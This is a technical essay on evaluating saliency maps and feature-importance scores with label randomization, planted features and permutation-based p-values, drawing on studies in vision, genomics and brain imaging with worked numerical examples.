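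Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores can change even if the network behaves the same way near the image. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two different scores, two models can receive those scores and still respond identically to changes around the input. For example, let $f(x) = x$, and let $g(x)$ equal $x$ when $x \geq 0.5$ and $3x - 1$ when $x < 0.5$. At $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives 1 for $f$ and 2 for $g$, although the functions differ only below 0.5. Permuting the labels could likewise change a map by changing the network's output for a black baseline image.

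The conclusion can also depend on the similarity measure. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of clothing images from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a Spearman correlation of 0.001. A researcher who reported only one measure could conclude either that the maps were fairly similar or that they had nothing in common, depending on the measure.

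### Checking a claim that a method passes

A paper that reports a pass should give enough detail to rule out these alternatives:

- the number of images compared and of networks trained on each set of labels
- the random-label network's accuracy on its training labels and on held-out images
- the similarity between maps from networks trained on the same labels
- results with and without the signs of the scores
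- the class explained, whether the true, predicted or assigned one

Barkan and colleagues base their claim for Gradient Activation Maps on one MNIST image, a handwritten 1. They display side by side its maps for the class "one" from two networks, the first trained on the true labels and the second on random labels. They report no accuracies, similarity scores or seed control for this test. The method's scores can't be negative, so signs are not an issue.

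They conclude that the method passes because it produces an adequate map for a network trained on true labels but not for one trained on random labels. But the random-label network might use the digit's strokes to memorize the image, and a correct map would then mark them. A method that copied the digit into the map for accurate networks and drew noise for all others would also produce such a pair of maps. The maps are even harder to judge because the scaling stretches each layer's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, so scores between 0 and 0.001 look as strong as scores between 0 and 1,000.

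### Networks that must use a planted feature

To test whether a map is correct, researchers need to know what evidence the network uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) created such networks in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by controlling the labels. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained ResNet-34 networks from random weights to tell two species apart. Before training, they kept each image's label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$, the labels contain no information about the birds, just as they would after a full permutation.

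They then altered every image whose new label was positive, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or dimming the centre. A network that ignores the altered region cannot have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$ on new images. The probability that a guessing network would get 95 per cent of 200 test images right is about $10^{-44}$. High test accuracy therefore shows that the network uses the planted feature, whereas in the label randomization test a network can only memorize.

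For a map with scores $s_i$, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total that falls in the region $R$ where the alteration could appear:

$$A(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The watermark region matters in unaltered images as well, because a missing watermark is also evidence. For an accurate network, close to 100 per cent of the total attribution should fall in this region. Noise generated from the weights would fail this check, since only about 40 per cent of it would fall in a region that covers 40 per cent of the image.

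Of 100 networks trained at $r = 0.5$, 70 exceeded 95 per cent test accuracy. The five methods tested on them were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding image patches. None consistently reached a share close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. As networks became more accurate during training, the share rose clearly and consistently only for SHAP with the watermark.

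A low share does not always mean that the map is wrong, however. Consider a linear classifier with one planted feature and 100 irrelevant ones, all equal to $+1$ or $-1$:

$$S = 10\,m + 0.5\,(b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_{100})$$

The irrelevant terms mostly cancel, so the sign of $S$ matches the planted feature $m$ about 98 per cent of the time. But the absolute weights add up to 60, and the weight on $m$ is 10, so a correct gradient map assigns only 17 per cent of its total to the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other features might distract a network that is not perfectly accurate, but they consider the effect small because it can account for at most 5 per cent of predictions. The example shows that many weak influences can make up most of a map while causing few errors.

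They also trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. According to Shapley values, the averages over feature combinations that SHAP estimates, the planted region of a near-perfect network should get a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 80 per cent at $r = 0.7$. Many maps fell below this minimum, including some from SHAP. Partial randomization has a use here that it lacks in the label randomization test, because the planted feature provides an expected value to compare the maps with.

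The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The networks classified over 97 per cent of reviews correctly. They used attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores. Over 11 training runs, the articles received on average 10.3 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

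### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a feature without randomizing the labels. They placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal in them. The researchers then compared each method's maps with two reference maps. One was a plain mask of the background, and the other was this mask weighted by the method's own map of the background without the animal.

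| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients over noisy copies) | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The two methods with the worst match to the plain mask have the best match to the weighted mask. A high value in the last column shows only that adding the animal changed little in the rest of the map. Adebayo and colleagues take the high values as evidence that the maps identify the background, but noise generated from the weights would also score high. Such noise gives the same map with and without the animal, so it matches the weighted mask exactly everywhere outside the animal.

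Zhou and colleagues also object to the plain mask. They found that a network trained on these images could reach high accuracy on the animals alone too, so a correct map might mark both the animal and the background. A dog-shaped hole in the background is also informative. Random labels remove this ambiguity because they make the animal useless for predicting the label.

In the study's test with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, a wrong label hardly changed an image's map, though the network may not have learned many of the wrong labels. A map may therefore fail to reveal a single wrong label among mostly correct ones, even if permuting every label changes it drastically. A score for how strongly each training example affects the network's prediction for that example was better at finding wrong labels. When the training set was searched in order of this score, 50 mislabelled images turned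 up after an average of 11 per cent of the set, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a random search.

### Features the user does not know about

In the label randomization test, the researcher sees maps from both networks and knows which labels are random. A user normally has one network and doesn't know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of prepubescent children and trained a network to estimate age groups.

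They confirmed that the network used the tag by adding it to other X-rays. A network counted as relying on the tag if more than 85 per cent of its predictions switched to the tagged class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did so for any planted feature. The table gives the average SSIM for each comparison:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
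|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-using network's maps of tagged X-rays and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's maps of tagged X-rays and the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both networks' maps of untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the network used it, but also to some extent when it did not, so a user who saw a highlighted tag could wrongly suspect a normal network of relying on it. Guided Backpropagation matched the mask best in both cases, so it was the best at finding a known tag and the most prone to false alarms.

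On untagged X-rays, three of the four methods gave maps with an SSIM below 0.4, which the paper's scale describes as weak similarity. Yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about. Both can be true, because a user with only one network has no second map to compare and no tag to see. None of the paper's measures compares two normal networks, so retraining alone may explain part of the difference between the maps.

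They also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3 to a network that relied on a planted feature, whether or not they had been warned about such features. Only warned participants who used TCAV, which measures a network's dependence on a concept the user names, clearly rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

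Cardozo and colleagues replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all from different starting weights. They then trained a classifier on the Integrated Gradients maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind. This design includes the effect of retraining, so differences that come only from the starting weights can't help the classifier.

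Its accuracy was 72 to 83 per cent on one collection of computer-drawn shapes and 99 to 100 per cent on another. On the second collection, it reached at least 98 per cent even for images that lacked the planted feature and came from classes that had never contained it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in those maps that would tell a person which network relied on the feature.

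## Many label permutations as a baseline for importance scores

The label randomization test usually involves retraining a network once to judge an attribution method. An older statistical practice is to retrain a model on many permutations of the labels to judge each feature's importance score. A feature's scores across these permutations form its null distribution, the spread of scores to expect when labels and inputs are unrelated. A high score on the real labels is evidence that the feature is related to them only if permuted labels rarely produce a score as high.

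### The permutation p-value

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on the true labels and record the importance $E_j$ of each feature $j$.
2. Permute the labels, retrain the model in the same way and record the new scores.
3. Repeat this for $B$ random permutations.
4. Count how many of the $B$ permuted scores are at least as large as $E_j$, and compute

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : E_j^{(b)} \ge E_j\}}{1 + B}$$

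Suppose a feature scores 0.12 with the true labels, and 3 of 99 permutations give it 0.12 or more. Its p-value is $4/100 = 0.04$. If no permutation reached 0.12, the p-value would be 0.01, the smallest that 99 permutations allow. With one permutation the smallest is 0.5, so a single retraining can't show that an individual score is significant.

The added 1 stands for the true labelling. If labels and inputs are unrelated, the true labelling is just one more random one, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show what happens when researchers divide the count by $B$ instead. An irrelevant feature then passes a threshold $\alpha$ with probability

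$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B + 1}$$

where $\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor$ is $B\alpha$ rounded down. With 20 permutations and a threshold of 1 per cent, this is 4.8 per cent. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) supplies a proof of the corrected formula for permutations that are all distinct. If some permutations repeat, the formula slightly overstates the p-value, which errs on the safe side.

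After each shuffle of the labels, the researcher has to repeat every step that uses them. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) shuffled the outcomes among patients 200 times and reran the whole analysis each time, including the choice of model settings. It tested the accuracy of the predictions rather than the importance of single features. This is a useful first check, because high importance scores are poor evidence about the outcome if the model predicts no better than chance.

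### Testing many features

Among 1,000 irrelevant features, about 40 will have a p-value of 0.04 or less. The Bonferroni correction corrects for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of features. With 99 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which becomes $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, so no feature can pass. A corrected p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19,999 permutations.

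Omitting the added 1 is most harmful here. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene matters, about 30 will score higher than in every permutation and get a p-value of exactly zero, which no multiple-testing correction can raise.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the selected features by sorting the p-values and comparing the $k$-th smallest of $m$ with $0.05\,k/m$. *A random forest based biomarker discovery and power analysis framework* combines this procedure with 1,000 permutations of the outcome, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/1,001. For 1,000 features, that p-value passes only if at least 20 features reach it.

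Researchers can also record only the largest score among all features in each permutation and compare every observed score with these maxima. This comparison already corrects for the number of features, so 99 permutations are enough however many there are. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this method to a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal signals into many features. Each feature's score was the difference in its average activity between two groups of inputs. In 200 permutations, the largest difference averaged 1.43, and 95 per cent of the maxima lay between 0.60 and 3.34. The true grouping gave 31.55. No network needed retraining, because the permutations changed only which inputs belonged to which group.

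The maximum works well only if all features have similar null distributions. A feature that scores high regardless of the labels will produce most of the maxima and keep the other features from passing the threshold.

### Random forests and variables with many categories

Random forests can give features with many categories high importance scores even when the labels are random. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the examples in two, using one feature at a time. A common importance score, the Gini importance, adds up how much the splits on a feature separated the examples by label. A feature with 2 categories can be split in only one way, but a feature with 10 can be split in 511 ways, and some of those will separate even random labels fairly well.

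A simpler score shows the size of the effect. Group $n$ examples by a variable with $k$ categories and measure the share of the label variance that lies between the groups. Over all permutations of the labels, this share averages

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

When the labels of 100 patients are randomly permuted, a variable with 2 categories explains on average about 1 per cent of the variance in the labels, and one with 10 categories explains about 9 per cent. If a patient's sex and hospital (one of ten) each explain 9 per cent of the variance in a diagnosis, their raw scores are equal, but the p-values are about 0.002 for sex and 0.45 for hospital.

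*Permutation importance* (Altmann et al., 2010) proposed such p-values as a corrected importance score, called PIMP. In simulations, uninformative variables did not get significant p-values, and the method recovered informative variables hidden among them. Forests that used only the significant variables also predicted better than other existing models.

PIMP shuffles the outcome and retrains the model, which leaves the correlations between features intact. It is easily confused with "permutation importance", which usually means shuffling one feature's values and measuring how much worse a trained model predicts.

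Altmann and colleagues save computation by fitting a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the permuted scores and computing the p-value from the fit. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* reports that the normal distribution works well in practice.

Fessina, Albora and colleagues (2022), in *Which products activate a product?*, used permuted scores to study exports. For each of 5,040 products, they trained a forest to predict from a country's activity in 97 sectors whether it would export the product five years later. They kept a sector's importance only if it passed a 95 per cent threshold and set the rest to zero. The sectors that passed were plausible, such as electrical machinery for vacuum cleaners. But about five of the 97 sectors would pass that threshold for each product even if none mattered.

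### Weight maps in brain imaging

Brain researchers often use a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives every voxel one weight. The weights form a map of the brain, and retraining the SVM on many permutations of the labels gives a null distribution for each weight.

In *Decoding the perception of pain from fMRI using multivariate pattern analysis*, Brodersen, Wiech and colleagues (2012) gave 16 people 120 laser pulses each, set close to their individual pain thresholds. After each pulse, participants reported whether it had hurt. The researchers trained an SVM to predict the answer from brain activity, then shuffled the answers and retrained it 2,000 times. In their accuracy tests, they shuffled answers only within a scanning session, because scans from the same session resemble one another for reasons unrelated to pain.

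With 2,000 permutations, counting can't produce a p-value below 1/2,001, so it can't rank the strongest voxels. Brodersen and colleagues therefore summarized the permuted weights of voxel $v$ by their mean $\hat\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_v$ and computed

$$t_v = \frac{w_v - \hat\mu_v}{\hat\sigma_v}$$

If the permuted weights follow a normal distribution, a score of 5 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Getting a p-value that small by counting permutations would take more than 3 million of them.

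To justify the normal approximation, Brodersen and colleagues tested each voxel's permuted weights for normality at the 5 per cent level, and fewer than 0.01 per cent of voxels failed. About 5 per cent should fail even if every distribution is exactly normal, so the test was probably too lenient, as happens when researchers estimate the mean and variance from the same values they are testing. Brodersen and colleagues also warn that the approximation may be poor in the far tails, where the high scores lie.

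There is a theoretical reason to expect a roughly normal distribution. *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging* describes an approximation for data with far more voxels than people, in which each weight is a linear function of the labels:

$$w_j = a_{j1}y_1 + a_{j2}y_2 + \dots + a_{jn}y_n$$

The numbers $a_{ji}$ depend only on the scans. If each label is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the weight has mean zero and variance $a_{j1}^2 + \dots + a_{jn}^2$, so researchers can calculate both without retraining. As a sum of many small independent terms, the weight is also close to normally distributed, at least near the centre of the distribution.

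During the pulse, the significant voxels were in the mid cingulate cortex, the somatosensory cortex, the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex. Brodersen and colleagues used this map only as an illustration, because the largest weights do not necessarily belong to the regions most closely related to pain. They based their conclusions on how well each region predicted pain on its own, and the two analyses sometimes gave different results. For example, before the pulse, the anterior insula appeared on the map but did not predict pain better than chance.

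Liu, Qin and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Neural Patterns of Functional Dyspepsia Using Multivariate Pattern Analysis*, calculated p-values by counting permutation results instead of fitting a curve to them. They compared 30 people with chronic indigestion to 30 healthy people, using 5,000 permutations. They kept voxels with p-values below 0.02, then tested whole clusters of at least 10 voxels. A significant cluster is evidence that the region contributes, but not that each voxel in it does.

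### The P-NET cancer network

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) trained P-NET on shuffled labels. P-NET is a deep network that uses a tumour's genetic changes to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread. Its hidden units represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 biological pathways in six layers, and it connects two units only where biologists have recorded a relationship. DeepLift gives each hidden unit an importance score, and researchers use the scores to rank the genes and pathways.

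Some units have far more connections than others and so receive more information, regardless of the data. To measure how this affects the importance scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained 51 networks with different seeds in each of three conditions. They measured performance on test data with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Condition | Data | AUC | Correlation with true-label scores |
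|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Genetic data from 1,013 patients | Similar to the published network | – |
| Shuffled labels | The same genetic data, random labels | Close to 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Deterministic inputs | Every gene altered if the cancer had spread, none altered otherwise | Close to 1 | 0.25 |

With deterministic inputs, all genes are equally informative, so systematic differences in their scores must come from the network's structure. The scores differed clearly between units and were reproducible across seeds.

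Scores from networks trained on shuffled labels were also reproducible. Esser-Skala and Fortelny take this as a sign that the scores reflect the network's structure rather than chance. They describe varying the seed between networks but do not mention drawing new labels for each. If all 51 networks shared one set of random labels, part of the agreement could come from those labels. The scores' strong correlation with reachability, the number of units with a path to a given unit, is better evidence for a structural bias. P-NET already adjusts its scores for each unit's direct connections, but does not account for longer paths.

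The correction first averages each unit's scores over the replicate networks, then applies quantile normalization, which gives the true-label and shuffled-label scores the same set of values while keeping the ranking within each. The differential score is the true-label score minus the shuffled-label score. AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, kept a strongly positive score, which fits its well-documented role in prostate cancer. MDM4's score also stayed positive. TP53, a gene with many functions and connections, had ranked among the top genes before the correction but got a negative differential score.

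A negative score doesn't mean that a gene is irrelevant. After normalization both sets of scores have the same total, so the differential scores add up to zero and some must be negative if any are positive. Consider three units with true-label scores of 9, 5 and 1 and shuffled-label scores of 2, 3 and 1. Normalization replaces the highest score in each set with 6, the middle one with 3.5 and the lowest with 1:

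| Unit | True labels | Shuffled labels | True, normalized | Shuffled, normalized | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 2 scores higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones, yet its differential score is negative because its rank fell.

To check the correction, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict the spread of lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 for the raw scores and from −0.02 to 0.47 for the differential scores. The correction thus made the rankings more specific to each cancer, although noise in the subtracted scores would also lower the correlations.

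### Subtracting a bias or rejecting the method

In the label randomization test, a correlation of 0.48 between true-label and random-label scores might count against DeepLift. Esser-Skala and Fortelny instead attributed it to the network's structure, with some justification. Experiments with deterministic inputs had shown that the structure alone creates differences between units, and reachability could plausibly explain how. A correlation of 0.48 also leaves much of the variation unexplained, so subtracting the random-label scores could recover a ranking that depends on the labels, whereas a correlation of 1 would have left nothing to recover.

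Their purpose was also different, since they wanted to know which genes matter in cancer, not whether DeepLift describes networks correctly. As with a digit's strokes, a high score for a well-connected unit can be correct for a network trained on random labels without being evidence that the gene matters in cancer.

Subtracting permuted scores corrects for the structure only if the structure adds the same amount to a unit's score whatever the labels, but it could multiply the score instead. Suppose two genes are equally relevant and would score 5 with true labels and 1 with shuffled ones, but one of them has connections that double its scores to 10 and 2. The differences are 4 and 8, so the better-connected gene still looks more important. A permutation p-value avoids this, because doubling a unit's true and permuted scores doesn't change how many permuted scores are at least as high as the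 true one.

The same property would help with saliency maps. For gradient times input, the shared factor is the pixel's value $x_i$. If $g_i$ is the pixel's gradient in the true-label network and $g_i^{(b)}$ its gradient in the $b$-th random-label network, then

$$|x_i\, g_i^{(b)}| \ge |x_i\, g_i| \quad \text{exactly when} \quad |g_i^{(b)}| \ge |g_i|$$

if $x_i$ is not zero. Gradient times input therefore gets the same p-value as the plain gradient at every such pixel, and the outline of the image no longer makes its scores look important. Pixels with the value zero get a p-value of 1.

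### Cost and memorization

Ninety-nine permutations require training 99 additional networks. Attri and Guth estimate that, for large training sets, memorizing permuted labels takes about 3.5 times as many epochs as the original training, so the total is about 350 times the original training. Averaging over seeds increases this further. If the observed score is an average over 51 networks, each permuted score must be too, which requires 5,049 additional networks. Esser-Skala and Fortelny could train their 153 networks on a laptop because P-NET is small.

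*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes building the null distribution from networks with the same architecture but randomized weights. This takes less compute than training networks on many label permutations, but it can't show whether a result depends on the labels.

Memorization can also make the null scores as large as the real ones. P-NET's scores from shuffled labels were similar in scale to its original scores. Chatterjee and Zielinski's example, with one shared feature and four individual ones, shows the effect on p-values. If two of the four labels are positive and two negative, they can be arranged in five other ways. Four of these shift all the weight to the individual features, and the fifth reverses every label and every weight.

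| Feature | Absolute weight, true labels | Absolute weights, other arrangements | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Individual | 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2 | 6/6 = 1 |

The individual features contribute to the true-label model but get the highest possible p-value, because a model that memorizes relies on them much more. The shared feature stands out, though four examples are too few for a significant result.

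Importance scores based on held-out accuracy are less vulnerable. A network that memorized random labels has chance accuracy on new images, so hiding a feature can't systematically lower that accuracy.

### One feature given the others

Permuting the labels breaks their link with all the features at once, so the null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of all of them together. A small p-value for one feature is evidence against this joint hypothesis, but it doesn't establish that the feature itself adds information.

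Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of irrelevance. A feature $X_j$ is marginally irrelevant if it is independent of the label $Y$, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds nothing once the other features $X_{-j}$ are known:

$$I(X_j; Y) = 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. If the labels are independent of all features together, both equations hold for every feature, but otherwise a feature can satisfy one equation without the other. Suppose the label equals the brightness of one pixel, and a neighbouring pixel has a correlation of 0.9 with the label. The neighbour is conditionally irrelevant, but if the importance score is the correlation with the label, it scores 0.9. Permuted labels give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for 100 images, so the neighbour's p-value will be as small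 as the number of permutations allows.

Testing the joint hypothesis can also miss features that matter. Suppose a least-squares model is fitted to 100 examples, with uncorrelated features of variance 1 and labels of variance 1. One feature explains almost 99 per cent of the label variance, another has a true weight of 0.05, and the remaining noise has a variance of 0.01. The estimate of the small weight has a standard error of 0.01, so the weight is five standard errors from zero. When the labels are permuted, all their variance acts as noise, and the standard deviation of the estimate rises to 0.1. This gives a permutation p-value of about 0.6.

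Scores that always add up to 1, like those of Fessina and colleagues, have a similar problem. With permuted labels, the scores for 97 sectors average about 0.010. If one sector gets 0.6 with the true labels, the other 96 average only about 0.004, so a sector with a small real effect may not stand out from the permuted scores.

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, test each feature given the others. They predict feature $j$ from the remaining features, shuffle only the prediction errors among the test examples, and add them back:

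$$\tilde{x}_j = \hat{x}_j + (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^{\text{shuffled}}$$

Chamma and colleagues measure a feature's importance by shuffling the part of it that the other features don't predict and recording how much the network's loss increases. The network doesn't have to be retrained, but each feature requires a model that predicts it from the others. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the score tends to zero as the sample grows if the feature adds no information to the others. Shuffling the whole feature instead can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score when it is correlated with relevant ones, however many test examples there are.

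This approach suits separate clinical measurements better than pixels. Neighbouring pixels often predict one another so well that little variation remains to shuffle. Every pixel in a region may then score close to zero, even if the region determines the network's prediction.
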